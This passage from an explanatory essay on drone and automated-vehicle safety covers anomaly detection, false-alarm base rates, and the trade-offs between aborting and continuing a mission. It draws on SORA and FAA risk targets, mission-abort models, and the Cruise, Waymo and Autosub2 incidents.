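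Because the states depend on procedures, an operator has some influence over which conditions count as abnormal. For example, writing a standard procedure for flying with one weak motor formally makes that condition normal. This can change what evidence the operator has to provide, since regulators ask for different evidence for normal and abnormal conditions. EASA warns operators against the similar trick of enlarging the operational volume with areas they never intend to use in order to change what counts as the adjacent ground.

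### Four awkward cases

**Strong wind that was forecast.** Perez and colleagues list weather separately from faults and give each wind speed a probability. For the surf aircraft, 20 knots has a probability of 0.27, so it's part of ordinary operation. SORA gives a similar result because the operations manual sets a maximum wind speed. Wind below that limit is normal, and wind above it is anomalous even if the forecast was perfect. The forecast is still useful because it lets the operator choose the safest response, which is to stay on the ground.

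Normal wind can cause poor performance. In a 20-knot wind, the surf aircraft's chance of holding its position within five metres fell below 0.8 even with no fault. Perez and colleagues suggest that the controller needs improvement or that the aircraft is near its performance limit on that path. Classifying the wind as an anomaly wouldn't help with either problem.

**Another aircraft nearby.** In 2013, Perez and colleagues included other aircraft among the faults that describe anomalous scenarios. JARUS treats crewed traffic as something to expect, at a rate that depends on the airspace. It sorts airspace into four risk classes and, where the remaining risk requires it, asks for a means to detect the other aircraft, decide what to do, act and check the result. JARUS's approach seems better here, since a helicopter near a hospital is normal. The anomaly is a loss of safe separation, or a helicopter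 that the drone fails to detect. The 2013 list has the practical advantage that anyone who uses it for testing has to put other aircraft into the simulator.

Two deviations that are harmless separately can cause a failure when they occur together. Suppose a delivery drone has enough charge for 30 minutes of flight and needs 20 minutes to get home. Cold weather alone cuts the charge to 24 minutes, and a headwind alone lengthens the trip to 25 minutes, so the drone can still get home in either case. With both, it runs out of charge a minute before it gets home. An operational design domain with separate limits for temperature and wind would allow this flight because neither limit is broken, but a limit on the energy left at landing would prevent it.

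The surf aircraft shows a similar interaction. In still air, a faulty aileron servo reduced the probability of holding horizontal position only slightly, from 0.982 to 0.975. In a 20-knot wind, the aircraft with the same fault almost always strayed too far and did much worse than a healthy one. Testing the fault only in calm air, and the wind only with working servos, would have given little warning of this.

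**A vision system that misreads an unfamiliar scene.** Suppose a drone chooses where to land using a neural network, a program that has learned from example images to recognise open sand. Someone puts up a large sand-coloured canopy on the beach. The network labels the canopy as open sand, and the drone descends towards it. The camera works, the software runs as it did in testing, and the weather and location are inside the operational design domain.

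Engineers call the underlying problem *distribution shift*, meaning that the inputs in operation differ from those in training. A network's test score is an average over images like the ones it was trained on, so a rare kind of scene hardly affects it. If canopies appear in one test image in 10,000 and the network misclassifies every one, its accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points. During a festival, when canopies cover half the possible landing sites, the same network will misclassify half the sites.

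The case doesn't fit neatly into Lussier and colleagues' categories. They assign a mistake in designing a decision procedure to fault tolerance, and incorrect knowledge that comes from a poor view of the environment to robustness, but the canopy involves both. It doesn't fit SORA neatly either, because nobody has a reason to leave standard procedures until the drone is nearly on top of the guests. The operation therefore seems to go from normal to emergency without an abnormal stage in which to intervene. The case should certainly count as an anomaly for the purposes of robust autonomy, so a list made only of broken parts and bad weather will be incomplete for any aircraft with a learned component.

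### How a system detects an anomaly

The simplest way to detect an anomaly is to check a value against a limit. Lussier and colleagues give the example of RoboX, a mobile robot with software that checks its speed against a maximum. RoboX also has *watchdogs*, timers that raise an alarm if a critical program stops responding. Limit checks need little computation and are easy to understand, but they can be slow to detect a fault. If a fault makes an aircraft drift sideways at half a metre a second, a five-metre limit on position error won't trigger for ten seconds.

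A preflight test that puts a load on each servo might reveal a cracked gear tooth while the fault is still dormant, before a gust could make the gear fail in flight.

Comparison with a model can detect trouble sooner. The software subtracts the reading that the model predicts, given the commands so far, from the measurement:

residual = measured value − predicted value

If an aircraft doesn't roll right when commanded to, the residual for its roll rate (the difference between the expected and measured rates) grows well before the aircraft has drifted far. NASA's Deep Space One probe, launched in 1998, used this kind of comparison to trigger diagnosis.

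Sensors are noisy, so the residual is never exactly zero, and designers must choose how large it may get before the system raises an alarm. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution and the alarm sounds at three standard deviations. Noise alone then causes an alarm in 0.27% of checks. With ten checks a second, that is about 97 false alarms an hour. If the designers require three residuals in a row beyond that limit, and each check is independent of the last, the rate falls to about one every 1,400 hours.

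Real checks aren't independent, because a gust can disturb an aircraft for several seconds and produce dozens of large residuals in a row. Designers have to wait longer or set a higher threshold, and both delay the detection of real faults. Perez and colleagues suggested trying to shorten the surf aircraft's 12-second detection time before replacing its servos with better ones. That is sensible as long as the faster detector doesn't flag gusts as broken servos.

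Neither method works well for the canopy. There is no simple limit for a camera image and no equation that predicts what the next beach will look like. Engineers instead measure how far an input is from the training data. One common way is to take the list of numbers z with which the network represents an image internally, and compute

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here μ is the average of those lists over the training images, and Σ describes how they vary. A large d means the image is unlike most of the training set. The designers can set the alarm threshold so that d exceeds it for, for example, 1% of a fresh set of ordinary images.

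That 1% holds only while ordinary flights resemble those images, and a change of season can raise it sharply. Distance from the training data is also only a rough guide to error, because the network may classify a strange scene correctly and a familiar one wrongly. Worse, the network mistakes the canopy for sand because its internal numbers for the two are similar, and that similarity may also make d small. A network's own confidence is no safer a guide, since networks can be very confident about inputs unlike their training data.

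A different sensor, such as a laser rangefinder, has a better chance because it would show a flat surface three metres above the rest of the beach, whatever the surface's colour. Lussier and colleagues recommend doing one job by several methods when the surroundings are uncertain, and here that remedy is also a way to detect the anomaly.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if anomalies are rare. Suppose that an anomaly occurs on one flight in 1,000, and that the monitor catches 99% of anomalies and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal flights. In 100,000 flights there will be about 100 anomalies. The monitor catches 99 of them and misses one. It also raises false alarms on 999 of the 99,900 normal flights. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

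99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. Silence is much more informative, since only about one silent flight in 99,000 has an anomaly.

A monitor that caught every anomaly, with the same false-alarm rate, would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 9% to 9.1%. Reducing false alarms would help far more, but for half of all alarms to be real, the designers would have to cut the rate from 1% of normal flights to about 0.1%. Even 1% is demanding, because with ten independent checks a second on an hour-long flight, each check could raise a false alarm only about once in 3.6 million times.

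A second monitor could help. If it has the same error rates as the first but errs independently, and the system acts only when both raise an alarm, about 91% of those alarms are real, but the pair catches 98% of anomalies instead of 99%. Independence is a strong assumption. Two networks trained on the same beach photographs will probably both mistake the canopy for sand, while a network and a laser are less likely to make the same mistake.

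The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often anomalies occur in the test. If engineers injected a fault into half of their test flights, 99% of the monitor's alarms would be real. In the surf example, where nearly one flight in four has a servo fault, the figure would be 97%. Neither figure would apply to the same monitor in a fleet with one anomaly in 1,000 flights. Readers can estimate the share for such a fleet by redoing the calculation with the false-alarm rate on normal flights and a realistic rate of anomalies.

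In the example, a system that aborts at every alarm would abort about ten normal flights for each flight with a real anomaly. Needless aborts carry their own risks, so the best response to a doubtful alarm may be something milder, such as a second look at the landing site.

### Anomalies that nobody listed

The 99% catch rate in the example applies only to anomalies that engineers have thought of, because they can't measure a rate for any others. The strict condition on robust autonomy is limited in a similar way, since it covers every anomaly on the regulator's list but no others.

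*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss et al., 2020), a report on a series of workshops, gives reasons to think that any list of anomalous conditions will be incomplete. Autonomous systems work in environments without clear boundaries, and those environments may change abruptly or contain adversaries. A safety argument is useful only in its intended context, which includes the faults and threats that its writers considered. Twenty possible causes of trouble can also combine in more than a million ways, and testing one combination a minute would take about two years.

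The standard reply is that designers can plan for effects instead of causes. Whether an aircraft loses thrust because of an empty tank, ice, a bird or a broken fuel pump, it has to glide to the best landing place within reach. Whether it loses its position because of jamming or a dead receiver, it needs another way to navigate or a way to land without one. An aircraft has only a few essential functions, so the list of effects is short. If there are six such functions, they can fail in 63 combinations, which a team can test in an afternoon at the same rate.

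Existing designs already do this in places. SORA's rule that emergency procedures begin at the edge of the contingency volume works for any cause, even an unforeseen one. In the robots Lussier and colleagues describe, the software that supervises a plan can try another method when a task fails, and reports that the plan has failed only when it has run out of methods. According to the National Academies volume, damage can shrink the range of speeds and manoeuvres an aircraft can safely fly, so the controller must identify the new limits and stay within them. Knowing what caused the damage may help, but the controller can learn much of what it needs from how the aircraft now responds.

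I find this reply mostly convincing for an aircraft's basic functions, but it has gaps.

 

The right response sometimes depends on the cause. An aircraft that has run out of fuel can glide for several minutes to an empty field, but one with an engine fire may have to land sooner. One cause can also have several effects. A failed power supply might disable thrust, positioning and the radio link at once, so a response to lost position that relies on the radio link would not work. A short list of effects also brings back the problem of averages, because "lost thrust" covers an aircraft at 300 metres over the sea and one at 20 metres over a street. The regulator would have to split that entry at least by height and by what lies below.

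Planning for effects helps least in the canopy example, because the drone has thrust, knows its position and responds to every command until it lands on the guests. Designers could add "the camera can't be trusted" to the list of effects, with a response such as climbing away and using a laser to choose another site. But that response would start only if a monitor raised an alarm, and a monitor that checks how closely scenes resemble the training images may not raise one.

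## When continuing is safe and when aborting is safe

Aborting a mission can be dangerous because the aircraft still has to fly to a landing place with whatever has just gone wrong. That flight takes time, may cross ground that the planned route avoided, and often ends in an unrehearsed landing. An abort can also endanger other aircraft. Nagarajan and colleagues describe drones that respond to a lost radio link by climbing, or by flying back to the last point where the link worked. The operator expects this, but it may completely surprise a nearby pilot who hasn't heard about the lost link.

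A fair comparison therefore counts the risk of each response from the moment of the fault until the aircraft reaches a safe state. For a response r to an anomaly a, the risk is

P(H | a, r) = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) S(t) h(t) dt

Here T is the time the aircraft needs to reach the safe state, λ(t) is the loss rate at time t, S(t) is the chance that the aircraft is still flying then, and h(t) is the chance that a crash at that moment harms somebody. A risky landing adds another term. Aborting usually makes T smaller but can make h much larger.

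### Over the sea or over the town

Suppose a fault gives a drone a constant loss rate of 0.01 per minute, whichever way it flies. It can finish its mission by flying on for 20 minutes over the sea, or turn back and land after 8 minutes over a town. A crash harms someone once in 1,000 times at sea and once in 20 times in the town. The chance of losing the drone within T minutes of flight is 1 − e^(−0.01T).

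| Response | Flying time | Chance of losing the drone | Chance of harm per loss | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Continue over the sea** | 20 minutes | 18% | 0.001 | 0.00018 |
| **Return over the town** | 8 minutes | 7.7% | 0.05 | 0.0038 |

Continuing loses the drone more than twice as often as returning, but it is about 21 times safer for other people. If the limit p* were one in a thousand, as in the earlier examples, only continuing would meet it.

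This result hardly depends on the loss rate. Even if every drone that continued fell into the sea, the risk of harm would be 0.001, about a quarter of the risk of returning. The result depends mainly on a crash being much less likely to harm someone at sea than in the town. If the sea route crossed a sailing regatta and the chance of harm per crash there rose above 0.021, returning would be safer. The drone therefore needs to estimate what is below it at least as accurately as it estimates its own damage.

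There may also be better options than the obvious two. If the drone could fly back around the town in 14 minutes, staying over water, its chance of being lost would be 13% and the risk of harm would be 0.00013, the lowest so far. The example shows that the response most likely to save the aircraft can be the worst one for the people below, but it doesn't show that continuing is generally safer, because flying back around the town is also an abort.

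### When the safe state is far away or missing

Aborting seems easier for cars because they can stop. Engineers of automated cars call the resulting state a *minimal risk condition*. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) gives the definition used at the time by SAE International, an engineering standards body, as a state that a person or the automated system puts the car into to make a crash less likely when finishing the trip is impossible or unwise. By March 2022, the British standards body BSI had a vocabulary entry, *Minimal risk condition*, whose definition required a "stable, stopped condition".

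BSI adds that the right form depends on where the car operates and what has gone wrong. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances) might stop at once, because it can no longer sense the area where it would pull over.

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) treats a *minimal risk manoeuvre* separately from the condition it leads to. It sets requirements and tests for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. A car could perform either one perfectly and still end up stationary in fast traffic at night.

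A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term "minimal risk condition" ambiguous. "Minimal" could mean the lowest risk the car can still reach, or a risk low enough to accept. If a car's steering fails in the outside lane, stopping there may be the least bad option, but few people would want it to stay there for an hour. For robust autonomy, a safe state has to be one where the risk is low enough to accept.

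Sometimes a car can't reach a safe state by itself. Connected Automated Driving's *dynamic driving task fallback*, an online entry based on SAE's vocabulary, describes this for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves under certain conditions but may prompt a person to take over. Such a car might pull over by itself when there is a clear hard shoulder, but not when there is none. SAE allows this because a person is ready to take over. A car with no one ready to take over would have to avoid roads without a shoulder or have another acceptable way to stop on them.

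Aircraft face a harsher version of the same problem. In the offshore mission that Nagarajan and colleagues discuss, a drone carries spare parts to a wind farm. Its designers allowed it to respond to an abnormal condition by returning home or, as a last resort, deliberately crashing into the sea to protect nearby people and turbines. Open water makes this last resort possible, but Nagarajan and colleagues point out that a crash could harm marine life, which is a reason to try to save the aircraft first.

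Their humanitarian drone, which delivers supplies after floods or storms, has no such last resort, because no area is known to be safe for it to crash in. A field that was empty on the map may now be full of people who have fled their homes. The aid agency may also need the drone for the next delivery, so losing it could lead to deaths even if the crash hurts no one. The drone has to find somewhere to land with whatever control it has left.

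One way to prepare is to keep a landing place within reach throughout the flight. When two plans achieve the same goals, Nagarajan and colleagues would rank the one with an extra reachable landing site higher. But reach changes quickly. A fixed-wing drone that glides ten metres forward for every metre of height it loses can cover 3 kilometres from a height of 300 metres in still air, but only 1.5 kilometres at an airspeed of 20 metres a second into a 10-metre-a-second headwind. A field that was a safe option on the outward flight may therefore be out of reach after the drone turns into the wind.

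### Mission abort policies

In reliability engineering, a *mission abort policy* is a rule, chosen before the mission starts, for when a system should stop its task and begin a rescue procedure such as flying home. *Probability of Loss Assessment of Critical k-Out-of-n:G Systems* (Myers, 2009) started the study of these policies. Reliability is defined over a stated time, but an aircraft that may abort has no single stated time. It has to keep working either for the whole mission or, if it aborts, until it has landed.

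An abort policy can reduce aircraft losses, but the aircraft then completes fewer missions. In an invented example, an aircraft has three flight computers and can fly with one. Each computer fails at a rate of 0.01 an hour, and the mission lasts ten hours. If the aircraft never aborts, it is lost on about 9 missions in 10,000. If it aborts when the second computer fails, and can land within an hour, it is lost on about 2.5 in 10,000, but the share of missions it completes falls from 99.9% to about 97.5%.

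Levitin and Finkelstein (2017), in *Optimal Mission Abort Policy for Systems Operating in a Random Environment*, count *shocks* instead of failed parts. A shock is an event such as a lightning strike, and in their model each one raises the aircraft's failure rate by a fixed amount. The aircraft aborts after shock number m. They calculate two probabilities:

- R, the *mission success probability*, is the chance that the aircraft completes its mission.
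- S, the *survival probability*, is the chance that it completes either the mission or the rescue.

A low m makes the aircraft abort more readily, which raises S and lowers R. If the aircraft never aborts, R and S are equal, because it can survive only by finishing the mission.

The rule has an exception for shocks that come late. Levitin and Finkelstein give the example of a surveillance aircraft that flies 1,250 kilometres at 212.5 km/h, with two emergency landing fields along the way. After five hours, its destination is the closest place to land, so the aircraft continues regardless of the shock count.

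An operator could choose the m that gives the highest R while keeping S above a set level, such as 0.9. In mild conditions, the aircraft can meet that level without ever aborting. In severe conditions, it can't meet the level even if it aborts after the first shock, so it shouldn't take off.

Levitin and Finkelstein (2026), in *Optimal mission abort policy for the heterogeneous two-component system*, also choose the time after which the system no longer aborts. In their example, two copies of a program run the same 100-hour task on separate servers. Hackers attack each server about once every 50 hours, and each attack is more likely to succeed than the one before. A program can abort by moving its data to safe storage, which takes 0.8 times as long as the program has been running. Attacks during the move are half as frequent but can still succeed.

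When corrupted data is nearly as bad as a failed task, the best policy is to abort after the first attack only if it comes within the first 26 hours. Moving the data would be faster than finishing the task until about hour 56, but aborting between hours 26 and 56 would give up a task that still has a fair chance of success. Based on the paper's figures, a single program that never aborts finishes its task, and so keeps its data safe, about 49% of the time. If it follows the 26-hour rule and doesn't wait for the other program, it finishes about 36% of the time but keeps its data safe about 63% of the time.

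When two programs share one channel to safe storage, only one can use it at a time. Levitin and Finkelstein apply the same idea to two delivery drones that need a technician to guide them home at low altitude, where electronic interference is weaker but the drones could hit obstacles. While the technician is busy with one drone, the other has to continue its mission, and if the wait is too long, it should finish the mission instead of aborting. An abort procedure that works well for one machine may be unavailable when two machines need it at the same time.

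Most of these models assume perfect shock detection, but *Optimal mission aborting under imperfect shock detection* (Luo, Xing and Levitin, 2025) allows for missed shocks and false alarms.

### What the policies leave out

In the 2017 model, a failed mission costs C_F and a lost aircraft costs a further C_L. The aircraft is lost with probability 1 − S, and survives without completing its mission with probability S − R. The expected cost is therefore

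(C_F + C_L)(1 − S) + C_F(S − R) = C_F(1 − R) + C_L(1 − S)

The model has no term for people on the ground. Levitin and Finkelstein mention casualties as a reason to care about survival, and saving the aircraft often protects people. But in the choice between the sea and the town, saving the aircraft endangers people on the ground.

Suppose that mission is worth $1,000 and the drone $20,000. Continuing over the sea has an expected cost of about $3,800, and returning over the town about $2,500, so returning is the better choice under the formula. This holds whenever the drone is worth more than about eight times as much as the mission. If an operator adds $10 million for each crash that harms somebody, the expected costs become about $5,600 for the sea and $41,000 for the town, and continuing becomes the better choice.

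An operator could try to include harm by raising C_L, but a single value can't represent the harm in both places. Raising it would make the town score even better in the formula, because fewer drones are lost that way. The cost of a loss has to depend on where it happens. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring (2025)* likewise uses one failure cost for both the mission and the rescue.

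Some models vary the cost of a crash, but they base it on what the owner loses. *Optimal system loading and aborting in additive multi-attempt missions* (Levitin, Xing and Dai, 2024) studies a delivery drone that makes several trips. The owner loses the drone and its payload if it crashes on the way out, but only the drone if it crashes on the way home after a delivery. The danger to a person under the flight path is much the same in both cases.

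Rocket launches have the opposite priority. A flight abort there means deliberately ending the flight, which usually destroys the vehicle. *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, has sections headed "Focus on Protecting the Public" and "Abort Should Never Increase Risk". The second would also be a good rule for drones, if "risk" means risk to other people.

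Mission abort theory is still useful for robust autonomy because its methods for calculating the chance of loss during a mission or a rescue provide part of what a regulator needs. The missing part is h(t), the chance that a loss at a given time and place harms someone. With h(t), an engineer could search for the policy that completes the most missions while keeping the risk of harm below a limit, which would have to be chosen separately.

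### How an aircraft decides

An abort policy chosen before take-off can't cover every combination of damage, weather and position, so a more capable aircraft has to decide partly in flight whether to continue or abort. A hypothetical delivery drone whose battery starts to fail illustrates the process.

The drone first *detects* that something is wrong when the battery's voltage is lower than its model predicts. Then it tries to *diagnose* the cause. A dying cell and a faulty voltage sensor can produce the same reading, but only the dying cell reduces the power that reaches the motors. To tell them apart, the drone can briefly draw more power and see whether the motors slow down. This test uses time and energy, so the drone should first do whatever is sensible in either case, such as stopping its climb.

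Next, the drone *estimates its remaining capability*. Sankararaman and Goebel, in *Computational Architecture for Autonomous Decision-Making in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, express this as a comparison between what the aircraft can do, C, and what a planned route requires, R (which here has nothing to do with mission success). Both are uncertain, so the quantity of interest is

P(C − R < 0)

Suppose the drone's battery has 15 minutes left, with a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes, and the destination is 12 minutes away, with a standard deviation of 1 minute. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the margin is 3 minutes with a standard deviation of 1.8 minutes, and the drone has a 4.8% chance of running out of power on the way. A playing field is 8 minutes away, with a standard deviation of 0.7 minutes. The chance of running out before reaching it is about one in 85,000.

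The drone then compares its options, and landing on the playing field isn't always the safest. If one in 50 crashes on the way to the destination would harm someone, continuing has a risk of about 0.001. Landing might have a risk of 0.0002 if the field is empty, but 0.01 during a football match, which is ten times the risk of continuing.

Sankararaman and Goebel sort possible routes into four groups. Two are safe, either because conditions are normal or because the risk is higher than normal but still acceptable. If a route is unsafe, the aircraft has to abort and either return to a landing site or ditch where it won't damage property. Sankararaman and Goebel leave the choice between landing and ditching to future work, although it is the hardest part of the problem when the only landing site lies beyond a town.

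Finally, the drone *acts*, on two time scales. Nagarajan and colleagues distinguish tactical responses, which deal with the immediate situation (for example, by reconfiguring the controls after an engine failure), from strategic ones, which change the mission's goals. They find that today's drones mostly rely on tactical procedures prepared in advance. These are quick and predictable, but a drone that always heads home when its battery is low will do so even if the next delivery point is closer and has a safe landing pad.

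The drone should keep updating its estimates as it flies. The University of Nottingham's *Decision Making for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, a research poster, proposes recalculating the probability of failure whenever a part fails or the weather or threats change, with some of the computation done before the flight. If that probability is no longer acceptable, the aircraft reconfigures its mission. But frequent updates can make a drone switch back and forth between two similar options until its battery runs out. A designer can prevent this by having the drone change course only when the new option is clearly better.

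### A simpler controller in reserve

The software that makes these comparisons may be too complicated to verify fully, especially if it includes a neural network. *Run-time assurance* is a way to use it anyway. A simple monitor tracks the aircraft while the complicated software flies it. If the aircraft gets too close to a limit, a switch hands control to a simpler backup controller that engineers have checked thoroughly. ASTM International's standard practice F3269 describes this arrangement for aircraft. Engineers need strong evidence that the monitor, the switch and the backup work, but they can accept weaker evidence for the complicated software.

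The handover has to happen before the aircraft reaches the limit, because the backup needs room to recover. Suppose a drone must not descend below 50 metres. The switch takes a second, and the backup can then slow the descent by 2 metres a second every second. The height it needs is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the descent speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. At 5 metres a second, the drone needs 11.25 metres, so the monitor should act at about 61 metres. At 10 metres a second it needs 35 metres, so the monitor should act at 85. A single fixed trigger height would be either too late for fast descents or needlessly cautious for slow ones.

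If a damaged motor halves the drone's deceleration, the slower descent needs 17.5 metres instead of 11.25. A monitor that still uses the figures for an undamaged drone would hand over to the backup at 61 metres, and the drone would drop below the limit. So the monitor needs either an up-to-date estimate of what the drone can do or a margin wide enough to cover the worst damage engineers expect the drone to survive.

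Run-time assurance also assumes that the monitor measures what makes the situation dangerous and that the backup's action leads somewhere safe. Three real cases show how aborts go wrong when such assumptions fail, although none of them involved this exact arrangement.

### A car that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked hard but hit her, and then it stopped. It then started to pull over and dragged her about six metres, reaching a speed of about 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

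In its recall report to the US road-safety regulator that November, Cruise said the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact because it gets the car out of traffic, but it is one of the worst things a car can do after running someone over. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software to keep them still after a crash of this kind.

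The car performed the manoeuvre as its designers intended, but it had misdiagnosed the crash. A test that gave the car a real side impact and checked whether it pulled over properly would have missed the problem. Testers would have had to check what the car did when it misunderstood a crash.

The case also shows why the safest response depends on the system's confidence. Suppose that staying in the lane has a one in 1,000 chance of causing another serious crash, and that pulling over is harmless unless someone is under the car, in which case it causes serious injury nine times in ten. Pulling over is then safer only if the chance that someone is underneath is below about 0.11%, so the car would need to be almost 99.9% confident that nobody was there before it moved. A car that has lost track of a pedestrian after hitting her can't be nearly that confident.

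### Cars that waited at dead traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit a large part of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service in the city.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but the outage produced so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross such junctions more decisively.

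On an ordinary day, one car loses little by waiting for confirmation, and waiting is probably a good idea. The trouble came when many cars asked at the same time. Suppose four people can each answer two requests a minute, eight in total, and an outage produces twelve a minute. The queue grows by four cars a minute. After half an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes. The two drones that shared one technician had the same problem on a smaller scale.

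Whether the waiting cars were in a safe state depends on which harms the assessment covers. A stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone, and it fits the phrase "stable, stopped condition" well. But a row of them across a junction can hold up an ambulance, which may lead to harm several streets away. An assessment that simulates one car at a time would miss this. The assessment would have to include the whole fleet and the people who answer its requests, since a power cut affects them all together.

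### A submarine lost under the ice

In February 2005, British researchers lost Autosub2, an uncrewed research submarine, beneath the Fimbul Ice Shelf in Antarctica. The inquiry reported in 2006 that the most likely cause was an abort command or a loss of power, though it could not be certain.

In open water, an abort is a sensible response to almost any serious fault. The submarine drops a weight, floats to the surface and waits for a ship to collect it. This works even if the propeller and the navigation system have failed. Under an ice shelf, the same action traps the submarine against the underside of ice hundreds of metres thick, where no ship can reach it.

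The submarine needs different responses to the same fault in different places. Before it reaches the ice, it can float up. On the way in under the ice, it should turn round while it still has power. On the way out, continuing and aborting the mission both mean making the same journey, as they did for the surveillance aircraft in its last hour. None of these responses helps if the propeller fails under the ice. The best protection against that is to run the submarine in open water for some hours before sending it under the ice, so that assembly faults may appear while it can still float up.

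Nobody was hurt, so the loss was acceptable by the standard of harm to people, but the researchers lost an expensive machine and the data on board. Mission abort theory suits their case because the machine's survival was their main concern. But under the ice, a rule that counted faults and then triggered the usual abort would have made matters worse. The rule would also have needed to account for the surface being out of reach.

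## The minimum acceptable level of safety

A risk limit such as "one in a thousand" means little until we specify what harm it covers, whom it protects, and whether it applies to an hour of flight, a whole mission or a single anomaly. Different choices can change whether the same aircraft meets the limit.

### What a limit has to specify

SORA, the risk assessment for drones, counts fatal injuries to people on the ground and in other aircraft. EASA justifies counting deaths on the grounds that authorities know what a fatal injury is and almost none go unreported. But this leaves out serious injuries, such as those of the woman whom the Cruise taxi dragged in San Francisco, who survived. SORA also omits damage to critical infrastructure, which countries view differently, though national authorities may add other harms such as environmental damage.

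SORA protects third parties, meaning people who have no part in the operation, whereas rules for airliners mainly protect the people on board. An actor who agrees to work under a camera drone gives informed consent to the risk, and the operator has to look after that person's safety separately.

Whether a safety limit is set per hour or per trip affects how much risk it allows. Suppose two delivery drones each cause one death per million flight hours, but one flies at 30 km/h and the other at 60 km/h. Both meet the same hourly limit, but on a 30-kilometre trip the slower drone carries twice the risk per parcel. The International Federation of Airworthiness prefers hours to flights or departures because time of exposure "relates best to our lives". That is reasonable for passengers, who are at risk throughout the flight, but people on the ground are at risk only while an aircraft is overhead.

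For the same reason, an average over the flight can mislead. Egis' *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem* explains that drone operators have tended to average the population density along a route, although JARUS's guidance describes this approach as more appropriate for crewed aircraft. If a drone spends 59 minutes over empty fields and one minute over a festival of 6,000 people, the average treats the festival as 100 people who are there for the whole hour, which hides the higher risk during that one minute.

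Perez and colleagues leave the choice of a numerical safety level to national aviation authorities. Dronedesk's drone glossary defines acceptable risk as what people are willing to accept given the benefits, and adds that each organisation will have its own level. Letting each organisation set its own level works when a company is risking only its own drone, but not when it endangers people under the flight path, who may get none of the benefits and have not been asked whether they accept the risk.

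### The rule for airliners

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) links the permitted probability of a problem to its severity. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current advisory circular (AC 25.1309-1B), applies this link to *failure conditions*, which are states of the aircraft, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, that result from one or more failures or errors.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
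|---|---|---|
| **Minor** | Slightly smaller safety margins, or some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| **Major** | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| **Hazardous** | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| **Catastrophic** | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

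The figure for minor conditions is only a reference, and manufacturers don't have to calculate it. A further rule is that no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is.

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It therefore limited all systems combined to one per 10 million flight hours. Checking the combined total for every aircraft was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, one per billion flight hours.

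The limits assume 100 such conditions, so an aircraft with 1,000, each exactly at its limit, would have ten times the intended total. The FAA describes the figures as aids to judgement, not goals for the accident rate. It also warns that a calculated probability of one in a billion isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### The target behind SORA

SORA sets a limit on harm and derives safety requirements from it. EASA gives the target on the ground as fewer than one death per million flight hours. In the air, the target is fewer than one collision with a crewed aircraft per 10 million flight hours where pilots avoid each other mainly by sight, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control separates them.

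An operator can't control deaths directly, so SORA converts the target into a permitted rate of losing control:

permitted losses of control per hour = target deaths per hour / expected deaths per loss of control

If a loss of control over farmland kills 0.001 people on average, the drone may lose control at most once in 1,000 hours. Over a town where the average is 0.1, the limit is once in 100,000 hours. JARUS sorts operations into six levels on this basis, and operators at the higher levels must meet stricter safety objectives and supply stronger evidence.

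### Why the two figures can't be compared directly

The airliner figure of one in a billion and SORA's one in a million measure different risks, so the first is not necessarily a thousand times stricter. The airliner figure applies to a single failure condition, of which an aircraft may have a hundred, while SORA's covers the whole operation, including crew mistakes. The airliner figure also limits events that kill at least two people, whereas SORA's limits individual deaths.

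A rough conversion from accidents to deaths reverses the order. If an airliner with 150 people on board had a severe accident once in a million flight hours, as the British authority assumed in the 1960s, and everyone died, the rate would be 150 deaths per million flight hours, which is 150 times SORA's target for people on the ground. The comparison is still unfair because nearly all of those on board chose to fly.

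SORA's two collision targets are also closer in expected deaths than in collision rates. If a collision in uncontrolled airspace kills two people in a light aircraft, the target of one collision per 10 million hours allows 0.2 deaths per million hours. If a collision in controlled airspace kills 150 people, the target of one per billion hours allows 0.15 deaths per million hours.

The biggest difference for robust autonomy is how the airliner rule treats pilots. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to put a probability on crew errors. If the crew can recognise the warning and the required action doesn't overload them, analysts may assume they carry it out. Suppose a combination of failures occurs once in 100,000 hours and is catastrophic unless someone responds correctly. With a crew, analysts may count the response as successful. If software responds instead and gets it wrong once in 1,000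 times, the calculated rate of catastrophe is one in 100 million hours, ten times the limit. The software could be better than the pilots and still look worse, because the calculation includes its error rate but not theirs.

### Three grounds for a limit

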